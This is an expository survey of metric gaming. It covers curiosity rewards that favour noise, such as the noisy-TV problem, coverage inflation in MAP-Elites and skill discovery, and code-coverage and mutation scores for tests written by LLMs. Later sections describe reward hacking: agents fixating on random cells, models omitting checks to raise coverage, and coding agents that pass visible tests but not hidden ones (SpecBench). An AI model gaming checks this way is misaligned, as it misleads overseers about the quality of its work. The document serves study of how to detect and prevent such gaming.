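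There are only four possible observations, and every second one shows whether the alarm is ringing. Over 10,000 steps, an inspecting agent sees the same "nothing happening" signal almost every time and earns about 200 from a count-based reward. An agent that divides its presses equally between the two display buttons spreads its observations over all four labels and earns about 364. Viteri and colleagues prove that in any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this reward skips the inspection. A surprisal reward with discounting has the same result. The first step gives 2 bits either way, but the display then gives 1 bit every second step for its random colour. These proofs concern the best policies under each reward, which a trained agent may not find.

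### From a warning in 1991 to a television in a maze

Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for mismatches between its model's predictions and reality, so that it would move on from what it could already predict. Soon after, his *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) pointed out that in an environment with random parts, such an agent will focus on whatever is inherently unpredictable and keep collecting reward there, even though its model can't be expected to improve. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) gives the example of an agent in front of a screen full of white noise, and contrasts it with one that always stays in the dark, where everything is predictable and equally uninteresting.

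Burda and colleagues built the television for a simulated maze with nine rooms, where the agent started in the room furthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a prediction-error reward typically learned to reach it every time.

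The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. The agent could now produce a surprise at any time without moving. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training some agents still reached the goal consistently.

The experiment used two of the four feature sets that the study compared.

- Raw pixels did badly in every game the researchers tried, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the prediction errors.
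- A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short summary, did fairly well but was somewhat unstable.
- Random features come from a network that keeps its random initial settings, so they do not change during training.
- Inverse dynamics features come from a network that learns to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. They should keep what the agent controls and drop the rest.

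Burda and colleagues tested the last two in the maze and reported the slowdown for both. The agent controlled the television's channel, so a change on the screen was a clue to its action, and inverse dynamics features did not filter it out as they might otherwise have been expected to.

Outside the maze, the same study provides good evidence for curiosity. Agents trained only on prediction error, using inverse dynamics features, scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of 48 Atari games, and the researchers saw no noisy TV effect in any game. They suggest that game designers lead players from one novelty to the next, so seeking novelty often means making progress. Losing a life also sends the agent back to the start of the game, which it can already predict well, so dying earns it little reward. But this link between novelty and progress depends on the game. When two curious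 agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew longer until the emulator broke down. Long rallies suited the agents' reward, but they are a poor way to win a match.

### Surprises that are not random

Burda and colleagues note that a weak learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or a limited view of the environment can keep an agent surprised even when outcomes are not random.

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) describe a surprise-seeking agent in a 3D maze game that kept firing a gadget at the walls because the visual effects were hard to predict. They instead stored observations from the current episode in memory and rewarded a new one only if the agent would need many steps to reach it from any stored observation. An agent that fires at a wall or changes a TV channel is one step from where it was, so it should get no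 reward. The method depends on a network that estimates the number of steps between two images, and the network may place a random picture far from everything in memory.

Whidden (2023), in the video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning*, describes a similar problem in Pokémon Red. He rewarded an agent for reaching screens that differed from ones it had already seen. The agent lingered in a spot with animated water and grass and people walking about, because the movement kept producing new screens. To fix this, Whidden raised the number of pixels that had to differ before a screen counted as new. A higher threshold excludes ripples on the water, but it may also exclude small changes that matter. A later version of his program instead rewards reaching new map coordinates, which animation doesn't affect.

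### Filtering out the noise

Researchers have proposed many ways to avoid rewarding noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) compared several on MountainCar, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. The study divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited in training. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control. Setting it above zero froze the car and replaced its position and speed readings with random numbers.

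| What the reward pays for | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Distance from remembered states (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Distance between successive states (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% |
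| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Inverse dynamics features lost the most. They remove noise unrelated to the agent's actions, such as leaves moving outside a window. But in this test the agent's own control produced the noise, as with the television in the maze. The network had to use the readings to infer whether the control was on, so the random numbers entered the features.

Random network distillation (RND) replaces the prediction of the next observation with an easier problem. One network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to give the same output. The reward is the difference between their outputs. The first network always gives the same output for the same picture, so a television with 30 channels stops producing reward once the second network has learned them all. Static can still produce reward because it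 keeps generating pictures that the second network has never seen.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026) show in *Curiosity-Critic* that how well a model learns under an RND reward can depend heavily on the input to RND's two networks. Their agent moved around a 30-by-30 grid while a model learned to predict the pattern of 200 black or white pixels in each cell. Each cell in the left half had a fixed pattern, while each cell in the right half showed a new random one at every visit. The model's error on the fixed patterns fell to 2.22 when RND received the agent's coordinates, but ended at 6.84 when it received the pixels, barely better than the 7.07 that a model would get by predicting grey everywhere.

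A third remedy trains several models and rewards the agent when their predictions disagree. The predictions disagree where the models have little data, but after training on enough static, the models all predict the same grey and the reward disappears. This method came closest to the best result on the noisy MountainCar, but it requires training more than one model.

A designer can also estimate the noise and subtract it. AMA uses a network with two outputs, one for the next observation and one for how far that prediction is likely to be off because of noise. If s′ is the next state, f the prediction and Σ the estimated noise, the reward is

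r = |s′ − f|² − λΣ

where λ is a weight. If the squared error in front of a television averages 4 and the network correctly estimates 4, the reward is zero when λ is 1. Until the estimate is right, the television still pays.

Hou and colleagues measured this delay with images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. AMA's reward took about 400 training steps to reach zero for both. Until then, the reward was higher for the random digits, so an agent would have favoured them. EDT, which measures distance from remembered states much as Savinov and colleagues do, gave higher rewards for the random digits throughout. No agent chose what to look at in this test, so it measures the incentive rather than an agent's behaviour.

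Another approach, from *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022), trains a network to extract from each outcome only what nobody could have predicted, such as which channel came up. The model receives this as an extra input when it predicts the outcome, so the channel no longer causes an error. But if the extra input also contains things the agent could have learned, the model can copy those too, and the reward for exploring them disappears. A further training term discourages this by making the extra input independent of the starting state and the action.

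*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that stores past prediction errors in a memory and rewards a new error only to the extent that the memory cannot reconstruct it. If a television keeps showing new pictures but the prediction errors resemble one another, the memory learns to reconstruct them and the reward falls. An agent could still earn reward from noise whose errors follow no pattern the memory can learn.

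### Paying for progress

In his 1991 paper, Schmidhuber proposed paying for improvement instead of error. In its simplest form, the reward is the model's error on an observation before a training step minus its error on the same observation afterwards:

r = error before the update − error after the update

An agent rewarded for progress receives 3 if practice in a new room lowers its prediction error from 8 to 5, and nothing if static leaves the error at 7.07. Schmidhuber tested a version of this in a world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed. The model's errors on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search. He did not report a comparison with an agent rewarded for raw prediction error, so the test does not isolate the benefit of rewarding progress.

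The simple version can still give a small reward for noise when the model learns from one observation at a time. A training step on a random picture brings the model's prediction closer to that picture, so the error on it falls a little, even though the next picture is no easier to predict. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the simple version did far better than raw prediction error but ended slightly worse than moving at random. They say this is because the error after one update is a poor estimate of how much noise a cell contains.

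Elmoznino and colleagues looked for a measure of progress that takes less compute. They used a sequence model, a network that improves its predictions as it processes more of a run, without further training. Their reward compares how well the model predicts the rest of the run with and without one observation in its record. An observation that helps the agent learn how its world works should improve those predictions.

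On average, this reward equals the information gained, plus a term for how much the observation by itself helps predict the next one, minus a term that vanishes in long runs. The second term can reward an agent for watching a television that changes channel at random but usually stays on each channel for a few steps. Seeing the current channel helps predict the next picture but reveals nothing lasting about the building, and the agent can earn this reward at every change. The researchers prove that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions equals the information gained in every environment. In a simpler setting, where the result of an action does not depend on the current state, their reward does approach the information gained as runs get longer.

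Even a reward for changes in belief can favour the worse explorer. Viteri and colleagues show that some of these rewards depend on how the evidence arrives, so an agent may receive more reward for learning partial information in stages than for learning everything at once. Rewarding the undiscounted total of information gained avoids this problem when there are finitely many possible environments and the agent gives each some chance of being the real one.

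### Learning Progress Monitoring

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), from Hou and colleagues, did best on the noisy MountainCar. It uses one network to predict the next observation and a second to learn how large an error the previous version of the first would typically make in a given situation. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It compares the first network's prediction with the actual next observation and takes the logarithm of the mean squared error.
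2. It asks the second network for the average log error that the previous version would have made here.
3. It pays the agent the second figure minus the first.
4. It stores the observation and the error, and updates both networks at regular intervals.

If the typical error was 0.10 before the last update and is 0.05 now, the reward is log 0.10 − log 0.05, or about 0.69. When the agent watches static, the average error stays the same, so the average reward is zero. Using an average for the old error is meant to avoid judging progress from a single noisy observation. Because of the logarithm, halving an error always gives a reward of 0.69, whether it falls from 0.10 to 0.05 or from 0.0010 to 0.0005, so the agent can get as much reward for refining a good prediction as for correcting a bad one.

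Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the reward is never smaller than a fixed multiple of the information gained and that the two reach zero together. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the proof does not establish this, because a lower bound still allows a less informative observation to earn more reward than a more informative one.

In the test with handwritten digits, LPM's reward fell to zero for both the fixed and the random sequences after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for AMA. The researchers then measured exploration in a simulated three-room maze with 2,176 states the agent could visit. In one version, a wall showed random pixels, and in another, the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph.

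| Version of the maze | States visited by LPM | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1,269 | EDT, with 1,276 |
| Wall of random pixels | 1,434 | LPM |
| Random photograph when idle | 1,340 | LPM |

LPM's figure without noise is calculated from its reported average of 1,347.6 over the three versions. The paper reports that LPM had the highest coverage in all the environments, but EDT was slightly ahead without noise. LPM's average was 7.6 per cent higher than the next best method's. LPM also visited more states with the noisy wall than without it, which is hard to attribute to the noise, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

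The MountainCar results show a similar pattern. Without noise, four of the other six methods covered more than LPM, two of them by more than 14 percentage points. With noise, LPM came first, 6 points ahead of the disagreement method, but its results varied by about 15 points across only five runs. Its advantage over inverse dynamics features, 67.0 to 12.8 per cent, is much too large to be due to chance.

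Hou and colleagues also ran three Atari games with and without noise. In the noisy versions, a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever the agent chose an idle action. LPM had the highest game score in four of the six cases. In Space Invaders, noise lowered LPM's score by 3.9 per cent, while EME, which had scored highest without noise, lost its entire score. Overall, the results support using LPM in environments where an agent may meet strong noise, but give less reason to choose it where there is none.

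### Subtracting a learned noise floor

LPM pays for recent improvement. Curiosity-Critic, the method that Bhaskara and Wang proposed in April 2026, aims to pay for all the improvement still to come. Its reward is

r = current prediction error − expected error once the model has learned all it can

The second term is the noise floor. It is 7.07 for a cell of static in the grid, which leaves no reward for the agent. For a cell with a fixed pattern it is zero, so a model error of 5 there would give the agent a reward of 5.

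Nobody knows the noise floor in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After each update of the model, the critic learns to predict the error that remains. Bhaskara and Wang expected this to be quick, because the critic only has to learn how hard a cell is to predict, not what it shows. The critic's estimate for the static came within 5 per cent of the true value after about 400 of the 35,000 steps.

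The researchers trained each method five times and measured the model's final error on the fixed patterns.

| How the agent chose where to go | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| At random | 2.35 |
| RND, given the coordinates | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise floor | 1.74 |

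The agent rewarded for prediction error is a clear case of metric gaming. Within a few thousand steps it was spending all its time among the random cells, where its reward never ran out, and its model learned nothing useful about the rest of the grid. The poor result for visit counts is harder to explain. Bhaskara and Wang say that counts spread the agent's visits over the grid whether or not a cell can be learned. But RND with coordinates, which also works much like a visit count, spent 52.8 per cent of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half and ended with less than half the error.

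Curiosity-Critic spent 70.9 per cent of those steps in the learnable half, compared with 95.3 per cent when the program was given the true noise floor. Part of the gap may come from the critic's training target, which is the model's latest error. Early on, that error is high for learnable cells too, so the estimated floor is too high and the reward too low in the places the agent should visit. Bhaskara and Wang point out that the opposite mistake corrects itself, because a cell with too high a reward attracts more visits, which give the critic more data. A reward that is too low may take longer to correct, because the agent visits the cell less often.

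The grid is also a favourable test for the method, because the critic receives the cell's row and column and all the noise is in one half, which is an easy pattern to learn. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tried the method with complex images or large games, and their comparison does not include LPM. Moving at random is a hard baseline to beat here because it works unusually well in an open grid with no walls, but that may not hold in a building with narrow doors.

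### Novelty bonuses for language models

Designers sometimes reward a language model for variety during training so that it does not settle on the first answer that works. One such reward is an entropy bonus, which grows as the model becomes less certain about its next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bonus peaks at about 16.6 bits per token, when the model picks each token uniformly at random and produces gibberish.

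This may be what happened when the larger of Çağatan and Zhao's two entropy bonuses made their models incoherent on the gridworlds. The models were probably trading task reward for more of the bonus, but without figures for these runs it is hard to tell whether their total reward had risen or training had broken down.

*CURIO* (2026) applies a prediction-error bonus to language models that search for new solutions to a problem. The bonus is the rescaled error of a second network that predicts how the model's internal representation will change. The model receives it only when it picks a token outside its most likely choices. An unlikely token may begin a new idea or a meaningless sentence, and both can be hard to predict. Training also scores the finished answer, which discourages nonsense as long as the bonus is small enough relative to that score.

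## Coverage of behaviours and of program code

A measurement grid can divide up things other than floor space. Engineers also count how many kinds of robot movement a search program has found, or how many lines of code a set of tests has run. These counts have the same weakness as a count of visited cells, because a cell can fill without the task it represents being done.

### An archive of behaviours

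Quality-diversity algorithms look for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. For example, a walking robot with a collection of gaits can try another when its usual one stops working. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, the most widely used of these algorithms.

MAP-Elites gives each solution, such as a program that controls a robot's legs, two measurements. Its fitness is how well it performs, and its descriptor is a short list of numbers for how it behaves, such as the share of time that each foot touches the ground. The algorithm divides the possible descriptors into cells and keeps at most one solution in each. It fills this grid, called the archive, by repeating four steps:

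1. It picks solutions from the archive at random.
2. It makes slightly altered copies of them.
3. It runs each copy once and measures its fitness and descriptor.
4. It stores the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy did better than the solution already there.

Researchers score the finished archive by its coverage, the share of cells filled, or by its QD-Score, the sum of the fitness of all stored solutions. Filling an empty cell with a solution whose fitness is above zero raises both.

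### Cells filled by luck

A controller may behave differently from one run to the next, for instance because the robot's joints start in slightly different positions. Suppose a controller belongs in one cell, but noise puts its measured descriptor in any of five neighbouring cells with equal probability. MAP-Elites runs many near-identical copies of it. On average, the copies fill all five cells after about 11 runs, and the coverage metric then counts one behaviour as five.

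Luck also inflates measured fitness. If noise changes the fitness by about 10 points in a typical run, the best of 100 equally good controllers will score about 25 points above its true average. MAP-Elites keeps that controller and never measures it again, so a controller with a higher true average may fail to replace it.

To find out how much of an archive is real, researchers run every stored solution many more times and place it in a new "corrected archive" according to its typical result. In the example, all five copies would typically land in the same cell, and the corrected coverage would fall from five cells to one. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) specifies that the search algorithm has no access to these extra runs, so the corrected score plays the same part as the hidden reward in a gridworld. The paper measures the damage with

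QD-Score loss = (QD-Score − corrected QD-Score) / QD-Score

An archive whose score falls from 1,000 to 600 on re-evaluation has a loss of 0.4.

Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, compared seven algorithms on four simulated tasks: a robot arm, a six-legged robot, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". Each archive had 1,024 cells, and they ran each algorithm ten times per setting. Earlier studies had averaged 50 extra runs per solution, but Flageat and Cully took the median of 512. They chose 512 because a comparison with 16,384 runs showed that the error had settled by then.

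MAP-Elites had the largest loss on every task. One comparison algorithm, which generated new controllers at random instead of altering stored ones, had a significantly smaller loss on every task except the ant. On the walker, this random search even ended with a higher corrected QD-Score than MAP-Elites (p < 0.01), although the only noise there was a change of about 0.005 in the starting positions and speeds of the joints. Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites keeps running similar solutions until one scores well by luck. Because the QD-Score combines the number of filled cells with their fitness, these results don't show how much of the loss came from emptied cells and how much from lower fitness.

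Noise also favours erratic controllers, because a controller whose behaviour varies a lot can land in many cells and so has more chances to be stored than a steady one. Coverage therefore rewards a lack of control, the opposite of what a robot's owner wants. MAP-Elites is a search procedure rather than a trained agent, but the result meets the test for metric gaming because the archive scores highly and no designer would accept it.

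One remedy is to run each new controller several times before storing it, but a budget of 1,024 runs then covers only 128 controllers if each is run eight times. With the smallest budget, this method scored below plain MAP-Elites, and on the six-legged robot and the ant it did no better. Flageat and Cully suggest that strict testing discards early controllers, which are unsteady but useful starting points for better ones.

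Storing new solutions first and re-evaluating them later worked better. In every generation, Archive-sampling empties the archive, runs each stored solution once more and puts it back according to its average results so far. Archive-sampling and a close variant did best on the ant task, the hardest of the four. Deep-Grid did best on the other three. It keeps several solutions in each cell and lets any new solution replace one of them, so a solution that scored well by luck cannot keep its place for long.

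### Skills that only have to differ

In an archive, the designer chooses which differences between behaviours count. Skill discovery leaves that choice to the learner. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, proposed a method known as DIAYN, in which an agent learns a set of skills without any task reward. A skill here is one policy with an extra input z, a label that tells it which behaviour to produce. *ELSIM* (2020) describes the training loop. The program picks a label at random, the agent acts on it, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to guess the label from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward grows with the probability q that the discriminator gives to the right label:

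r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where s is the state and p(z) is the chance of guessing the label blindly. On average, this reward approximates the mutual information between states and skills,

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill before observing the state, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With eight equally likely skills, H(Z) is 3 bits. The objective reaches its maximum of 3 bits when every state identifies the skill with certainty.

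The formula does not measure how different the skills are. Suppose a robot stands still and each of its eight skills bends its knee to a different angle, one degree apart. If its sensors are precise, the discriminator can always identify the skill, and the agent earns 3 bits per step. Now suppose the eight skills take the robot to eight different rooms, and all begin with the same ten steps down a hall. The discriminator can only guess during those steps, so they earn nothing. Over 50 steps, the robot that visits rooms earns at most 40 × 3 = 120 bits, while the one that bends its knee earns close to 150.

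*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes, in general terms, that DIAYN by default avoids visiting the same state with two skills. The paper suggests adding a task reward, adding curiosity or giving the skill label more structure.

The full DIAYN objective has two further terms:

I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

H(A | S) is the randomness of the actions in a given state, and I(A; Z | S) is how much an action reveals about the skill once the state is known. Subtracting the second from the first gives H(A | S, Z), the randomness of each skill's own actions. This randomness gives some protection against skills that differ only slightly, because it makes the knee wobble. If the knee wobbles by 5 degrees, the discriminator can't separate angles that are 1 degree apart, so the skills have to spread further apart than the wobble. The robot can still do this without leaving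 the spot.

DIAYN's skills were not all trivial. Eysenbach and colleagues report that walking and jumping emerged on simulated robots, and that on several benchmarks one of the skills solved the task. The objective permits skills that differ only slightly, but does not require them. The risk of trivial skills grows with the number of measurements in the state. According to *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (2022), it is easy to make skills recognisable through a small subset of the measurements when there are many. When the methods compared in that paper observed the complete state, DIAYN's skills gave less control over the robot's forward speed than the paper's own method did.

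### Rewarding distance instead of difference

Later methods reward skills for how far they take the agent. Two of them are LSD (Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery) and *METRA* (2023). Each skill is a direction z in an abstract space, and a network φ gives every state a position in that space. The agent's reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

which is how far the step carried it in the direction z. The network can't simply stretch the space to make every step look long. In LSD, two states can be no further apart in the abstract space than their measurements are, so a small change of posture earns little. In METRA, one time step can change the position by at most 1.

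As with potential-based shaping, the rewards over a run add up to (φ(sₙ) − φ(s₀)) · z, so only the first and last states count. A robot that twitches its knee back and forth ends where it began and earns nothing in total. One that keeps going in one direction for 100 steps can earn up to 100 under METRA's rule. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent acting uniformly at random can't maximise a reward of this form either, since its behaviour doesn't depend on the skill.

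The METRA paper reports that its method used camera images to find varied ways of moving for a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid, which it says no unsupervised method had done before. However, distance in time steps is still not the same as usefulness. A dial that a robot can turn a thousand clicks in either direction, at one click per step, offers as much distance as a long walk.

### Running code without checking it

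Software developers use coverage to judge tests. A test runs part of a program and usually checks the result. Line coverage, also called statement coverage, is the share of the program's executable lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at its decision points, so a test that only ever takes the "yes" side of a question covers half of that question's branches. This short function sets the price of a ticket:

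```
def ticket_price(age):
    if age < 18:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

A test that calls the pricing function for ages 10 and 30 runs every line and takes both branches, so line and branch coverage are both 100 per cent. If the test doesn't check the prices returned, it can fail only if the program crashes, so it will still pass when someone changes the child's price from 5 to 500.

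Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults, which coverage does not. A tool plants small faults in copies of the program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each copy. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, usually excluding those that behave exactly like the original program. The table shows the results of running three versions of the ticket test, all with full coverage, on four mutants.

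| Planted fault | No checks | Checks at ages 10 and 30 | Checks at 10, 18 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's price becomes 0 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Adult's price becomes 0 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| "<" becomes ">=" | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| "<" becomes "<=" | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Mutation score | 0% | 75% | 100% |

### How well coverage tracks the faults that tests find

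In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random test suites, each with 3 to 3,000 tests, from the existing tests of five large Java programs. They ranked the suites by coverage and by mutants killed, then compared the rankings using a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For line coverage, the coefficient was between 0.81 and 0.95. But larger suites both cover more code and kill more mutants, and among suites of the same size the coefficient was usually low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date library, it dropped from 0.80–0.85 to about zero when suite size was held constant.

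They also calculated how many mutants each suite killed among those it had reached. In HSQLDB, a database program, this share tended to fall as coverage rose (a correlation of −0.35), because tests that ran a lot of code caught little in it. Branch coverage and a stricter measure did no better than line coverage. Smaller cells reduce the error in a coverage score for a floor, but finer measures help less with code, because the error comes from counting a line as covered when a test has only run it.

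Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argue that suite size is not a confounding variable and that experimenters should not hold it fixed by comparing suites of equal size. A developer who adds a test changes size, coverage and fault detection at once, and nobody builds tests as random suites of a fixed size. In a separate analysis of 250 Java projects, which Chen and colleagues summarise, line coverage correlated strongly with mutants killed, and adding suite size to the model made no difference.

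The dispute matters less for metric gaming than for ordinary testing. Inozemtseva and Holmes studied tests that developers had written for normal use, so their result doesn't show what happens when someone writes tests to raise coverage. They still advise against using coverage as a target, and recommend it for finding untested parts of a program.

Coverage has a better record with fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran 10 fuzzers on 24 programs, 20 times each for 23 hours, and sorted 341,595 bug reports into 235 separate bugs. Coverage was very strongly correlated with the number of bugs found, but ranking the fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found gave different orders. Agreement between the rankings was 0.38 after an hour and 0.49 after a day,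 where 1 means identical rankings. Even when two fuzzers differed clearly on both measures, the one with higher coverage found fewer bugs on 10 to 15 per cent of programs.

Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme, later found in *In Bugs We Trust?* (2026) that much of this disagreement came from the bug counts. They repeatedly split the programs into two random halves and compared the fuzzers' rankings on each half. They used most of the 2022 data, which came from the FuzzBench platform, and new runs on Magma, a collection of programs with 138 known bugs.

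| Ranking on one half and on the other | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs and bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage and bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage was better than an earlier bug count at predicting which fuzzers would find the most bugs in other programs. On Magma, the two were about equally good. Bugs are rare, so a ranking by bug count depends heavily on which programs are tested.

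A fuzzer may also have less room to game coverage than the author of a unit test. The FuzzBench programs have built-in detectors that report memory errors during every run, so each new line a fuzzer reaches gets at least some check, which the fuzzer can't leave out.

### Language models that write tests

A language model writing unit tests chooses what each test checks. Suppose a developer keeps only the tests that pass and scores the model on their coverage. Adding a check can't raise the score but can lower it, because the developer discards the whole test if the model predicts the wrong answer. If each check independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a test with five checks passes with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The same test without checks passes unless the program crashes, so the model scores highest by leaving checks out.

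CodaMosa, which calls on a language model when its own search stops gaining coverage, generates tests without checks. TypeTest writes checks and discards tests whose checks fail. *Type-aware LLM-based Regression Test Generation for Python Programs* (2025), which describes TypeTest, gives this difference as one reason CodaMosa reached higher coverage in some parts of the programs. CodaMosa's designers chose to leave out checks, so the comparison shows that a coverage score can favour tests without checks, not that a model learned to omit them.

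*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) gives the example of a model prompted to write tests with high branch and line coverage. Its tests reached 100 per cent on both but killed only 4 per cent of the mutants. They used inputs such as day 0, which is clearly invalid, and day 2 or later, so they missed faults at the boundary, as the ticket test without age 18 did. The example was chosen to motivate the paper's method, so 4 per cent isn't a typical figure.

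*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes Meta's TestGen-LLM system, which accepts a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. Another Meta system, ACH, prompts a model to write tests that kill particular mutants. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports that, of the ACH tests that caught a fault every existing test had missed, 49 per cent added no line coverage, so a filter like TestGen-LLM's would have rejected them.

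More recent studies measure what generated tests check. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (October 2026) altered the values that functions returned and counted a change as caught only if a test's own checks failed, leaving out crashes. The checks caught 80.0 per cent of the changes to returned objects and 71.0 per cent of those to collections, but only 32.5 per cent in a category involving objects with default contents. This suggests that many tests confirm that an object exists without checking its contents. On a separate measure of control flow, the tests scored only 0.100 for "catch" blocks, which handle errors. The tests do check most returned values, so the models that wrote them were not simply running lines to raise a count.

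Adding more tests also seems to help less when an LLM writes them than when people do. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) repeated part of Inozemtseva and Holmes's study, this time with LLM-generated suites. The correlation between the number of tests and the mutation score was between −0.11 and 0.10, whereas Inozemtseva and Holmes found a moderate to very high correlation.

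Coding agents often fail to raise coverage at all. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 sets of changes that five agents submitted to software projects. When an agent changed both code and tests, its tests increased coverage of the changed code in 35.9 per cent of Java submissions and 22.5 per cent of Python ones. By the test used for robots, this is failure rather than gaming, because the coverage score is low too.

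None of these studies trained a model on a coverage reward and then looked for missing checks, so how often a trained model would learn to drop its checks is still unknown. The incentive to drop them follows from how coverage is calculated, and results from the prompted models show that very weak tests can reach full coverage.

### Rewarding tests for the faults they catch

A reward for killing mutants removes the incentive to leave out checks, because a test that never fails cannot kill a mutant. A milder problem remains, because a model can raise its score by writing more tests instead of better ones. *Ockhamareto* (2026) reports that a base model killed 14.5 per cent of mutants with an average of 2.53 tests, and 18.9 per cent with 3.43 tests after GRPO training on the mutation score of the whole suite. The score per test fell from 5.7 to 5.5 per cent, so the gain came entirely from the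 extra tests.

An extra test can never lower a suite's mutation score, and the model faced no penalty for adding one, just as a cleaning robot with no step penalty can go over the same floor again without losing reward. Because these suites did catch more faults, whether adding the extra tests counts as gaming depends on how much the designer minds slow and repetitive suites.

*MIST-RL* (2026) uses the equivalent of a first-visit reward. It records the mutants already killed and scores each new test only on the rest. If the first test kills six mutants and the second kills the same six and one more, the second gets credit for one. Ockhamareto goes further in assigning credit to individual tests. In its own comparison, its first test killed 33.3 per cent of mutants, while five tests from MIST-RL killed 31.3 per cent.

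The mutation score is still a proxy, and its denominator is uncertain. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them, and no tool can identify all of them automatically. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore excluded every mutant that a program's full set of tests failed to kill. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, this removed 9,630 of 27,565 mutants. The full set killed 65 per cent of all the mutants but necessarily scores 100 per cent after the exclusion, and the true figure lies somewhere between. Excluding a mutant that does behave differently from the original program raises the score, just as a robot's coverage ratio rises when its map shows free floor as an obstacle.

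Mutation testing also treats the existing program as correct. Suppose an adult ticket should cost 12 but the program charges 10. A test that expects 10 kills a mutant that charges 0, but it passes on the original program and misses the bug. A model could therefore earn a high mutation score by copying the program's current outputs into its tests, without considering what the program is for.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) comes closer to a program's purpose by measuring how much of the written request for it the tests reflect. Tests guided by this measure found over 30 per cent more faults than those guided by code coverage. But the measure depends on a model's internal attention and uncertainty, and the paper cautions that it may work less well with other families of models.

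Better tests don't always stop coding agents from gaming them. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents one set of tests, kept a second set hidden, and measured reward hacking as the gap between their results on the two sets. The researchers then added visible tests that combined several features and were about as difficult as the hidden ones. The results were mixed, and on a task to build a C compiler the gap grew by 25 percentage points. They conclude that broader tests help an agent that could do the work but lacked guidance, and can backfire when the combinations are hard to get right.

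## How stronger optimisation widens the gap, and how to detect it

A flaw in a score does no harm until an agent exploits it. A robot that can barely steer won't discover that five passes are enough to touch every cell in a room, but a better learner might. Researchers have studied this by proving which scores are safe to maximise, and by training weaker and stronger agents on the same flawed score.

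### When raising one score can lower another

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two reward functions. Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. If no such policies exist, the reward functions are unhackable, and an agent that raises the proxy can never make things worse.

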